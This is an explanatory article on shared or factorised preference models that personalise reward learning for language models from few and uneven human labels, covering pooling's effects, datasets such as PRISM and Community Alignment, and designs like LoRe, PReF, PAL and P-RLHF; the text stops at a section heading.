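# Learning shared preference models from few and uneven human labels

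## What is a shared preference model, and why not fit one reward for everyone?

A shared preference model is a statistical model that learns from many people's choices to predict which of two answers a particular person would choose. Developers of large language models need such predictions because they train their systems partly on human choices. They usually fit a single preference model to everyone's choices together. A shared preference model instead keeps track of who made each choice and describes each person by a few numbers. The idea comes from recommendation systems, which suggest films or products to people who have rated only a handful. Much of the criticism of fitting a single model comes from voting theory.

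### From choices to scores

A preference model learns from comparisons, in which a person, called a labeller, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine ranked answers gave 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The disagreements are some mixture of mistakes and real differences of taste, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

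A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer, and developers train it so that preferred answers score higher. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

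The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Lambert, it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks whose results a program can check.

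*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal outcome of this last step. The trained model's odds of producing A instead of B equal its starting odds multiplied by e^(β(r_A − r_B)), where β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. When β is large, even a small difference in score changes the odds a lot.

### What pooling does

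A pooled reward model is a single model fitted to everyone's labels. Halpern and colleagues observe that this treats labellers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. Pooling has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Two small calculations show what happens when they disagree.

Suppose 100 labellers compare answers A and B once each, and 90 choose A. The pooled model matches that share exactly with a score gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The ten who chose B might represent a tenth of the population, or they might represent half of it, if the recruiter happened to find very few of that half. The labels are the same in both cases, so the scores are too. At β = 3, a language model that began with even odds ends up favouring A by 729 to 1. Recruiting a thousand times as many labellers through the same channel would leave the gap at 2.2.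 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons recover only an aggregate that depends on the sampling scheme, the assumed label model and the loss function, not a neutral human preference.

Suppose the sample is perfectly representative but the strength of preference varies. Ninety per cent of people lean towards A and choose it with probability 0.6, while the other 10% choose B with probability 0.99. The pooled probability of A is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.541, so the pooled model ranks A first, with a log-odds gap of about 0.16. If each person's own log odds measure how much the choice matters to them, A is better by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405 for the majority, and B is better by ln 99 = 4.595 for the minority. Weighted by group size, these come to 0.365 in favour of A and 0.460 in favour of B, so average utility favours B. At β =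 10, starting from even odds, the trained model still gives A about 84% of the time, including to the minority, who would choose it only 1% of the time.

The discrepancy arises because pooling averages probabilities, and a probability stops at 1 however strongly someone feels. B is not necessarily the right answer, because someone may choose it 99 times in 100 out of carefulness rather than because they care more. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) notes that binary comparisons carry no information about the scale of a person's rewards. The calculation shows that two defensible ways of combining people's preferences can disagree, and that fitting a pooled model selects one of them without anyone having decided on it.

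*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which both problems occur at once. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Poorer students then miss information they badly need so that the majority can have a little more convenience.

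The same paper proves that, with unlimited data, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives. If disagreement amounts to the same random noise on every answer, this ranking matches average utility, and pooling does no harm. But the paper also proves that no method can, in general, recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Whether Borda is a bad rule is a matter of taste. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which many people would want from a public system, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

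There is some experimental evidence that this matters in trained models. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on both sets of labels did so on 25.1%. The conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much any group of people loses.

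Gârbacea's (2026) position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and argues that pooling optimises for an average user who may match no real person. Unanimous agreement produces a large gap between two answers' scores and an even split produces none, so the paper's claim that a pooled model cannot distinguish them is too strong. However, a pooled score does hide the difference between an even split and indifference. In an example from Poddar and colleagues, one group wants detailed answers and another wants concise ones, and the pooled model rates the two kinds of answer as equally good, as it would if nobody had a preference.

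### A table with nearly every cell empty

The data can be viewed as a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers, where each cell holds that person's choice. If 1,000 labellers each judge 20 of 10,000 pairs, they fill 20,000 of the 10 million cells, or 0.2%. Real tables are even emptier, because the number of possible prompts and answers has no practical limit. The task is to predict the missing cells.

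Fitting a separate reward model to each person would allow for everyone's differences, but 20 labels per person are too few. In the experiments in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), a language model represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, so even the simplest personal reward model has 4,096 weights to set. Countless settings of those weights reproduce all 20 choices but give different predictions for the twenty-first. Separate fitting also wastes information, because one person's labels can't improve the model of someone else with nearly the same tastes.

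One could instead fit a model for each demographic group, but Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object in *LoRe* that predefined categories overlook the variation inside them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that finer categories may leave far fewer respondents behind each estimate, for example when estimating for one combination of age group, gender and religion rather than for a gender alone.

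A shared representation is a compromise between fitting one reward for everyone and fitting a separate one for each person. It rests on the assumption that people's preferences differ along a limited number of directions. One direction might be a liking for long answers and another a liking for formal ones, although nobody names the directions in advance and the ones a program finds may have no neat description. The program learns the directions from all labellers' comparisons. Each person then needs only a handful of person weights, which give the strength and sign of that person's preference along each direction. Someone who dislikes long answers, for example, gets a negative weight for length, and someone who likes them gets a positive one. A person's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the answer's scores along the directions. With eight directions, each labeller needs eight numbers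 instead of 4,096, and 20 comparisons begin to be informative.

Pooling is the special case in which everyone has the same weights. At the other extreme, when there are as many directions as features, the shared representation amounts to a separate model for each person. Research on recommendation used this structure first. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) analyses a table of users' scores for items. A few hidden features generate the scores, and the researcher sees only noisy choices between pairs of items. Bose and colleagues applied the approach to language models, where the items are texts.

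It is an empirical question whether people's preferences over chatbot answers have such a structure, and whether ordinary amounts of labelling can reveal it. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from person-specific terms on two large public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment.

### Three shortages and two kinds of minority

"Sparse data" can mean at least three things here, and the remedies differ.

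If a labeller has given only a few labels, the estimates of that person's weights are imprecise, and a few more labels from the same person would make them more precise. *CoPL* (2025) focuses on settings where many users each contribute only a few comparisons.

A preference may also be shared by too few labellers. Suppose four labellers in a thousand care a great deal whether an answer quotes scripture, and each supplies 500 comparisons. That is plenty of labels per person. But the model has only a few directions, and including one that matters to four people improves the fit very little, so the program may well leave it out. If it does, no choice of weights on the remaining directions can express what these four want. The remedy is to recruit more people who share their preference.

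Uneven label counts cause a different problem. If one labeller gives 200 labels and nine others give 20 each, the first supplies 53% of the data. Eldagla and colleagues sum their training objective over all comparisons, so each person's influence is proportional to the number of labels they give. Bose and colleagues average within each person first, which would give each of these ten people a tenth of the influence. Equal weighting gives the noise in one person's three hasty labels as much influence as another person's long and consistent record, even though it sounds fairer.

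The word "minority" can mean two things here. A statistical minority is a group that supplies a small share of the labels, whatever its share of the population. Gârbacea notes that current datasets come mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated people, which makes most of humanity a statistical minority. A preference minority consists of people whose preferences few other labellers share, whatever their demographic group. Retired farmers might supply 1% of the labels but want the same answers as everyone else, so a pooled model would serve them well. A young American graduate belongs to the most heavily sampled group but may have preferences that few other labellers share. An audit that compares accuracy across demographic groups would detect any problem among the farmers but could miss the graduate.

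Gârbacea remarks that a person can also be outvoted on several traits at once, such as formality, detail and style. If 40% of people dissent on each of three unrelated traits, only 6.4% dissent on all three. A pooled model gets all three traits wrong for these people. A shared representation can still fit them, because many labellers inform each of the three directions and only the combination is rare. The scripture readers are worse off because the data lack the direction that would describe their preference.

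### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems reflect differing human values instead of one averaged preference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three aims that most later writers use. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Under Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of opinions a public finds acceptable), the system presents every reasonable answer. For a question about expanding a policy, those answers might be to expand it broadly, expand it with exemptions, or keep it as it is. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and drawing that line carelessly produces false balance.

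Steerable pluralism means that the system faithfully adopts a viewpoint someone specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. Developers must choose which viewpoints to allow, and specifying a viewpoint with a broad label, such as a nationality, can lead to stereotypes.

A system with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, its answers should fall in those proportions. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this reproduces common opinions even when they are harmful, and that for a general-purpose chatbot it is unclear whose distribution to match. Matching the overall distribution can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other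 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still reproduces the overall 50%, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

Writers disagree about where models of individual people belong in this scheme. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, with a single user's values as the viewpoint. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate but related field, because predicting one user's choices correctly does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population. Their distinction seems more useful for judging evidence. A shared preference model could supply the estimates that any of the three aims requires, but it can have high average accuracy on individuals and still predict poorly for the people whom pooling already served badly.

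## How few labels do people give, and how unevenly?

Modelling individual people's preferences requires data that record who made each choice, and many preference datasets leave this out. Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 labellers, but the released data doesn't identify who gave each label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the comparisons came from just 28 people.

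Two public datasets do identify each labeller by a code. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Community Alignment, released by Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, contains 233,319 comparisons from five countries. Researchers also test their methods on choices between summaries (Reddit TL;DR) and between chatbot answers (Chatbot Arena), and on simulated labellers. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses both of those datasets and two simulated ones, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

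| Dataset | Labellers | Countries | Labels per person | Several people on one prompt | Real labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 by birth, 38 by residence | Median 19 comparisons in 6 conversations | Only by chance | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | Median 67 comparisons in 26 conversations; maximum 249 conversations | 2,582 prompts with at least 10 people each | Yes |
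| Reddit TL;DR | – | – | 100 or 150 in Xu and colleagues' training data | – | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena | – | – | 25, or 12 for new people, in Xu and colleagues' experiments | – | Yes |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | None | Set by the experimenter | Set by the experimenter | No; the answers are synthetic too |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | None | Set by the experimenter | Set by the experimenter | No, though people rated the answers |

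Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in a separate study before they collected the Community Alignment dataset. Some papers, including the one by Eldagla and colleagues, mistakenly describe Community Alignment itself as a study of 15,000 people.

### Six conversations or twenty-six

A label means something different in each dataset. A PRISM labeller writes an opening prompt, sees up to four answers from different language models and scores each one from 1 to 100 on a slider that hides the number. The conversation continues with the model that scored highest, and at every later turn the labeller scores two more of its answers. This gave 68,371 ratings over 27,172 turns. In Community Alignment, a labeller picks the best of four answers at each of two to four turns. Each pick gives three pairs, each matching the chosen answer with one of the others, but doesn't show how the labeller would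 rank those others. The median labeller's 67 picks become about 200 pairs, although three pairs that share a winner carry less information than three separate comparisons.

Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM labeller for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to the labeller and two on something controversial. This quota kept the number of conversations per person fairly even, but some labellers misunderstood it or lost count, and two denial-of-service attacks on the website interrupted others. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments with 1,029 PRISM labellers, each person had between 8 and 32 pairs held out for testing, with a median of 15.

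Community Alignment is much more uneven. The busiest labeller completed 249 conversations, nearly ten times the median. The 3,603 labellers gave 233,319 comparisons in total, a mean of about 65 each, which is slightly below the median of 67. A few very busy labellers would normally pull the mean well above the median, so many others must have given far fewer than 67.

Researchers often drop the people with few labels. Eldagla and colleagues kept only English-language labellers with at least 50 usable pairs, then sampled 200 of them, who had a median of 225 pairs. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of people with at least ten conversations. Such filtering is a reasonable way to test whether a method works when data are plentiful, but the results describe the most diligent labellers, and the method may perform quite differently for someone with five labels.

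Simulating labellers avoids the shortage of labels. In HelpSteer2, a simulated labeller is a set of weights on the qualities that human raters scored. PersonalLLM draws its labellers from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that add up to one. Such labellers can be much easier to predict than people. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a pooled reward model predicted 88.8% of the PersonalLLM labellers' choices, against 63.2% for real people on Reddit TL;DR with 100 labels each. The tasks also differ, so simulation may not explain the whole gap. Still, if a model can score 88.8% on a benchmark while ignoring who is choosing, there is little room to show that modelling individuals helps.

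### Many people on the same prompt

PRISM labellers write their own prompts, so nearly every prompt is judged by only one person. If two people's ratings differ, they may have different tastes, or they may have asked different questions and seen different models' answers. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, men ask about aliens more often, and GPT-4 is poor on that subject. Men would then rate GPT-4 lower even if their tastes were no different. A few labellers did write near-identical prompts by chance. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious labellers asked some version of whether God exists. The researchers found that people's preferences still differed on such prompts.

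When many people choose among the same answers to the same prompt, a researcher can count how many prefer each answer. Without this overlap, the count depends on a model's predictions of what the other labellers would have chosen. Overlap provides the ballots that a voting rule needs and the proportions that a system with distributional pluralism should match. It also shows whether two people agree with each other more often than with everyone else, which is direct evidence of lasting differences in taste. According to Zhang and colleagues, Community Alignment is the first general preference dataset with such overlap. In DICES, an earlier dataset, several people judge each conversation, but only for safety.

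Ten judges per prompt is still a small panel. If a population splits evenly between two answers, the share choosing each answer in a random sample of ten will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. A group that makes up 10% of the population will be absent from about 35% of such panels (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Panels of this size can reveal common disagreements but will often miss preferences held by a minority.

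The shared prompts are also fairly mild, because Zhang and colleagues instructed the language model that wrote them to avoid politics, human rights, health and several other sensitive subjects. Labellers could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but nobody else judged the answers. Community Alignment therefore doesn't have many people judging the same answers about contested subjects such as abortion. PRISM covers contested subjects, but without many people judging the same answers.

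### Who is missing

Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and required fluent English. They drew samples of about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. These two samples make up roughly 40% of the labellers. They recruited the rest separately in 33 other countries, but the regional labels can mislead, since 94% of the "Middle East" participants are from Israel. About 99% of the text is in English. The researchers say the sample still skews White, educated and Western, and includes only internet users who chose to do this kind of paid task.

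They also used the ratings to test how a narrow sample affects which language model is chosen. They drew 100 Americans at random, found the model those people rated highest on average, and looked at how the wider American sample had rated it. Then they did the same with 100 white Americans. When the panel was all white, the chosen model's average rating across the whole population tended to be higher, but its ratings from non-white participants were lower. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the less representative panel.

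Samples also shrink over time. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited the original participants back two years later to try personalised models, and 530 took part.

Community Alignment covers more languages, with 66% of its comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. But the labellers had to read instructions and write explanations in English, which Zhang and colleagues think may have kept out people with less education. In France, half the labellers had at least some graduate education and 6.5% had no education beyond secondary school. People over 55 struggled with the labelling software and needed help by video call. In India, 4% of the labellers were over 55 and 69% were men.

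After a second round of recruitment, the researchers picked a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country. The Americans in this subset are slightly more politically imbalanced than the full group of American labellers. In the subset, 33.7% lean left and 14.5% lean right, compared with 32.8% and 16.8% in the full group. Giving more weight to an under-sampled group's labels can correct some skews, but not if the group has no labellers.

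### When the answers are too alike

Collecting more labels from more people can still fail to reveal what they prefer if the candidate answers hardly differ. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone telling a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a labeller's choice may show which tone they like, but it can't show whether they wanted a mention of faith.

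The same thing follows from the weighted sum that a shared representation uses to score answers. A person's weight w on a direction affects the choice between answers A and B only when multiplied by d, the difference between the two answers along that direction. If d is zero, no number of such comparisons will reveal w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison carries p(1 − p)d² of information about w, where p is the probability of choosing A. For choices near even odds, cutting the difference to a tenth cuts the information to a hundredth, so 2,000 comparisons then provide as much information as 20 did before.

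PRISM has this problem partly by design. About 56% of its ratings compare two answers from the same model, assuming every later turn had two answers. The researchers found that answers from the same model were more alike in style and content, and closer in score, than answers from different models. They also told the models to keep answers under 50 words so that length would not sway people. The models often exceeded this limit, but the instruction still makes it harder to learn who likes long answers.

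#### Evidence that models answer alike

To find out how far models' answers fall short of the range people want, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples matched to the national population. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3, Meta's language model. The researchers selected the other three to vary along a dimension of values, with one at each end and a balanced one between them.

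The main analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's position was their average score. People differed widely within every country, but the five countries looked much alike.

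The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the answers. In tests, its labels had matched the researchers' own on 80% to 91% of pairs. In English, nearly all the models' answers favoured secular-rational and self-expression values, but 59% of people leaned further than any model towards traditional values, survival values or both. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably widen the range. Some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

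The 41% figure warrants some caution because the main analysis excludes every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, well above the 25% expected from random picking, so many people evidently liked the default answer, whatever its values. The exclusion also leaves few choices per person, with a typical American's score on each dimension resting on about three if the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts. Picking at random among the three remaining answers would then produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so chance probably explains a fair part of the spread between people. This affects the size of the mismatch, but not the finding that models cluster.

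#### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, so if a model's most likely answer is secular, all four candidates probably will be. Under negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues do this by instructing one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values. The share of candidate sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, averaged over models, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction doesn't name either value.

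They then tested whether the added variety makes values easier to learn. They took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama 3.3. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best fitted a target value. The researchers trained language models on those picks and had GPT-4o compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means training brought no improvement. The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

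| Target value | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Negatively correlated answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases, across four training methods, two model sizes and four values. Asking one model for varied answers was more useful than sampling 21 models separately. The paper's claim that standard methods "cannot learn" these values from PRISM's answers is too strong, since one method reached 65% for survival values. The paper summarizes win rates after fine-tuning on the new answers as around 70% to 90%, which is also generous for secular-rational values, where several results were between 54% and 65%.

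This experiment used no human preferences. GPT-4o supplied the labels and also graded the results. The comparison between the three candidate sets is still fair, because GPT-4o graded all of them. But it acted as a single labeller with one fixed value and thousands of labels, whereas the median person in Community Alignment gave 67. The experiment shows that varied answers make a value learnable when labels are abundant. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only these two dimensions, and a model asked for diverse values may still leave out a preference that is rare in its own training data.

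In Community Alignment, opening turns offer three negatively correlated answers and one default answer, and later turns offer four negatively correlated answers.

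## How does a shared representation let one person's labels inform another's?

Most labellers give too few comparisons to train their own reward model, so a shared representation supplements their labels with other people's. Each comparison adjusts both the labeller's own weights and the directions that everyone shares. Adjusting those directions changes the predictions for people who have never seen the answers being compared.

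### The factorised reward

A language model reads the prompt x and the answer y and produces an embedding, e(x, y), which is a list of numbers representing the text. Eldagla and colleagues use a pretrained reward model that produces 4,096 numbers, and they leave it unchanged while fitting everything else. A matrix V then turns the embedding into K scores, one for each shared direction. Each column of V holds 4,096 numbers. To score an answer on that direction, the program multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in the column and adds up the results. Finally, person u's weights, w_u, combine the K scores into a single reward:

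r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Researchers call this reward factorised because the 4,096 numbers of a personal reward model are the product of a shared factor, V, and a personal one, w_u.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards. If Δ is the difference between the embeddings of answers A and B, then

P(u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Δᵀ V w_u))

Suppose answer A scores 0.8 higher than answer B on the first of two shared directions and 0.4 higher on the second. Ruth's weights are 1 and 0.5, so for her A is better by 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, and she prefers it with probability 0.73. Omar's weights are −1 and 0.5, so for him the difference is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and he prefers A with probability 0.35. They differ only because their weights on the first direction have opposite signs. A pooled model would have to give them the same probability.

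Sharing directions across people greatly reduces the number of parameters to fit. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, separate linear reward models for the 1,029 PRISM labellers would need 1,029 × 4,096 = 4,214,784 parameters. With K = 8 shared directions, the model needs 32,768 parameters for the directions and 8,232 for the person weights, a total of 41,000, or about 1% as many.

### What one label changes

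To fit the model, a program starts from rough directions and weights and adjusts them in many small steps to make the recorded choices more probable. Suppose person u chose A over B, and the current model gave that choice probability p. The step for this comparison makes two changes, where η is a small constant that sets the step size:

- w_u increases by η(1 − p) VᵀΔ
- V increases by η(1 − p) Δw_uᵀ

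The factor 1 − p means that a surprising choice changes more than an expected one. Only person u's own weights move, but the change in V affects everybody. For another person v, comparing two other answers whose embeddings differ by Δ′, the predicted log odds change by

η(1 − p) × (Δ · Δ′) × (w_u · w_v)

The dot product Δ · Δ′ is large when the two pairs of answers differ in the same way, and w_u · w_v is large when the two people have similar weights. If either is zero, one person's label has no effect on the model's prediction for the other. Ruth's and Omar's weights have a dot product of −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, so when Ruth picks A, the model assigns a lower probability to Omar picking a similar answer. Labels from someone who reliably disagrees with Omar are therefore as useful for predicting his choices as labels from someone who reliably agrees with him. A labeller with weights of 0.5 and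 −1 has a dot product of zero with Ruth, so her choice doesn't affect the model's predictions for that person.

The embedding lets one person's labels inform another's even in a dataset like PRISM, where nearly every prompt has a single labeller. Labels from two people who judged entirely different answers can still inform each other if the answers differed in similar ways, whereas a film recommender that identifies films only by title can't connect two people who have rated no films in common. But if the embedding barely captures some quality, such as whether a joke is funny, labels that depend on it carry little information from one person to another.

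The second change also explains why the model learns rare preferences poorly. Each direction moves in proportion to the labeller's weight on it, so only people who give a direction some weight help to shape it, and few people do so for a rare preference.

Fitting directions and weights together is harder than fitting either alone. If the directions are fixed, finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression, which has no false optima. Fitting both at once can get stuck in many places. For example, if all the weights and directions started at zero, they would never change, because the update to each is a multiple of the other. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which applies the same structure to image generation, alternates between fitting each person's weights with the shared part fixed and updating the shared part with the weights fixed.

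Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) address the problem in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* by choosing a better starting point. They arrange the choices in a table of people against pairs of answers, apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few patterns that best reproduce a table, and then refine the result by maximising the likelihood. When they instead trained ten models on the same data from random starting points, accuracy varied much more, especially for new people. Their method requires several people to judge the same pair, which PRISM doesn't provide, so they had language models act as labellers until each PRISM prompt had 50 labels.

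### Four designs

The best-known designs share this structure but are based on different assumptions about how people differ. LoRe (Bose and colleagues) and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) add up weighted scores. PAL (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an answer is from a person's ideal. P-RLHF, presented in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), has no separate reward model and adjusts the language model itself to each person.

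| Design | Person u's score for an answer | Person weights | What everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | w_u · R(x, y) | None negative, adding up to 1 | K reward functions, R |
| PReF | λ_u · φ(x, y) | Positive or negative, any size | K reward functions, φ |
| PAL-A | −‖f(x, y) − f(P w_u)‖² | None negative, adding up to 1 | K prototype ideal points, P, and a map, f |
| PAL-B | f(y) · G(x) w_u | None negative, adding up to 1 | K prototype functions of the prompt, G, and a map, f |
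| P-RLHF | β ln(π_u(y) / π_0(y)), where the embedding V w_u steers π_u | Positive or negative, any size | A bank of K embeddings, V, and the language model |

Published accuracy figures don't show which design is best, partly because LoRe's figures came from data with a formatting error, as Eldagla and colleagues discovered.

#### Weighted sums: LoRe and PReF

In LoRe, each person's reward is a weighted average of K shared reward functions, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. No one's reward can therefore be more extreme than the shared functions themselves. In the simplest version, the matrix of directions described above defines these functions. Bose and colleagues also allow a small neural network in its place, or further training of the language model's earlier layers.

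In PReF, the weights can have any sign and size. Their size represents how consistently someone chooses. If Ruth's weights doubled to 2 and 1, she would still favour the same answers, but she would pick A with probability 0.88 instead of 0.73. A careless labeller, whose choices are close to random, would get weights near zero. LoRe has no separate way to represent carelessness, so it can only give such a person a mixture of functions that nearly cancel one another, if one exists.

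#### Ideal points: PAL

PAL comes from a 1950 model by the psychologist Clyde Coombs, in which people prefer whatever lies closest to their ideal. Suppose someone likes answers of about 300 words and prefers them to answers of 100 or 700 words. If length were the only direction, a weighted sum couldn't express this, because a positive weight would favour 700 words and a negative one would favour 100. In PAL-A, a learned map f places answers and ideals in a common space, and the model predicts that the person will choose the answer nearer their ideal. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) point out that what they call a reward is in effect a distance, so lower values are better. The table puts a minus sign in front of it to match the other designs.

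The gap between the two approaches is smaller than it looks. For an answer of length ℓ and an ideal length a,

−(ℓ − a)² = −ℓ² + 2aℓ − a²

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. PAL is then a weighted sum of the first term, which has the same weight for everyone, and the middle term, which depends on the person. Chen and colleagues derive the general version of this for any linear map f. It implies that people differ in where their ideal lies but not in how sharply they dislike departures from it.

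PAL-B lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so the same person can want a brief answer to a factual question and a long one to a request for advice. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B's score has the same form as LoRe's, with a particular choice of reward functions.

Both versions describe a person as a mixture of K prototypes. If the prototypes prefer 100 and 500 words, the model can represent any ideal length between them, but for someone who wants 800 words, the closest it can represent is 500. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model will fail for new people outside the range of its prototypes.

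Without an ideal point, a model can take a preference to an extreme, as an experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They took ten workers from the Reddit TL;DR summary data and replaced their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model wrote longer summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because a person who always prefers the shorter text would like an empty text best. But a real person who likes short summaries presumably still wants them to have some content. An ideal-point model could represent "short but not empty", provided the labels included some summaries that were too short.

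#### Personal embeddings: P-RLHF

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers. For each person, P-RLHF learns a block of extra lists and places it before the prompt, as if the prompt began with a few invented words. In the version with a shared representation, each person's block is a weighted mixture of K blocks from a common bank. Kirk and colleagues used this version for PRISM-X, with ten lists per block. In a model with 4,096 numbers per list, a separate block for each person would take 40,960 numbers. A shared bank of ten blocks would take 409,600, and each person would add only ten weights.

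The training method is a form of direct preference optimisation, in which an answer's implied score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. Every comparison counts twice, once with the labeller's own embedding and once with a generic embedding that stands for nobody in particular:

loss = −[α ln σ(s_u) + (1 − α) ln σ(s_0)]

σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. s_u is the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores when computed with the personal embedding, and s_0 is the same difference computed with the generic embedding. The constant α sets the weight of each, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their TL;DR experiment. The generic part amounts to a pooled model trained alongside the personal one, and the system uses it for users it doesn't know.

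P-RLHF makes the weakest assumption about how people differ. The embedding passes through the whole language model, so doubling a weight may not double the strength of a preference, and people can differ in ways that no weighted sum of a few scores would capture. But this also makes it hard to say what the weights do. Everyone's labels also train the language model itself, so one person's labels can affect the answers the model gives others without going through the shared bank.

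Li and colleagues also tried a version without a bank, in which each person's embedding is the generic embedding plus an individual offset. This version assumes that people have something in common but that each person's differences from it are unrelated to anyone else's.

### Why a direction has no fixed meaning

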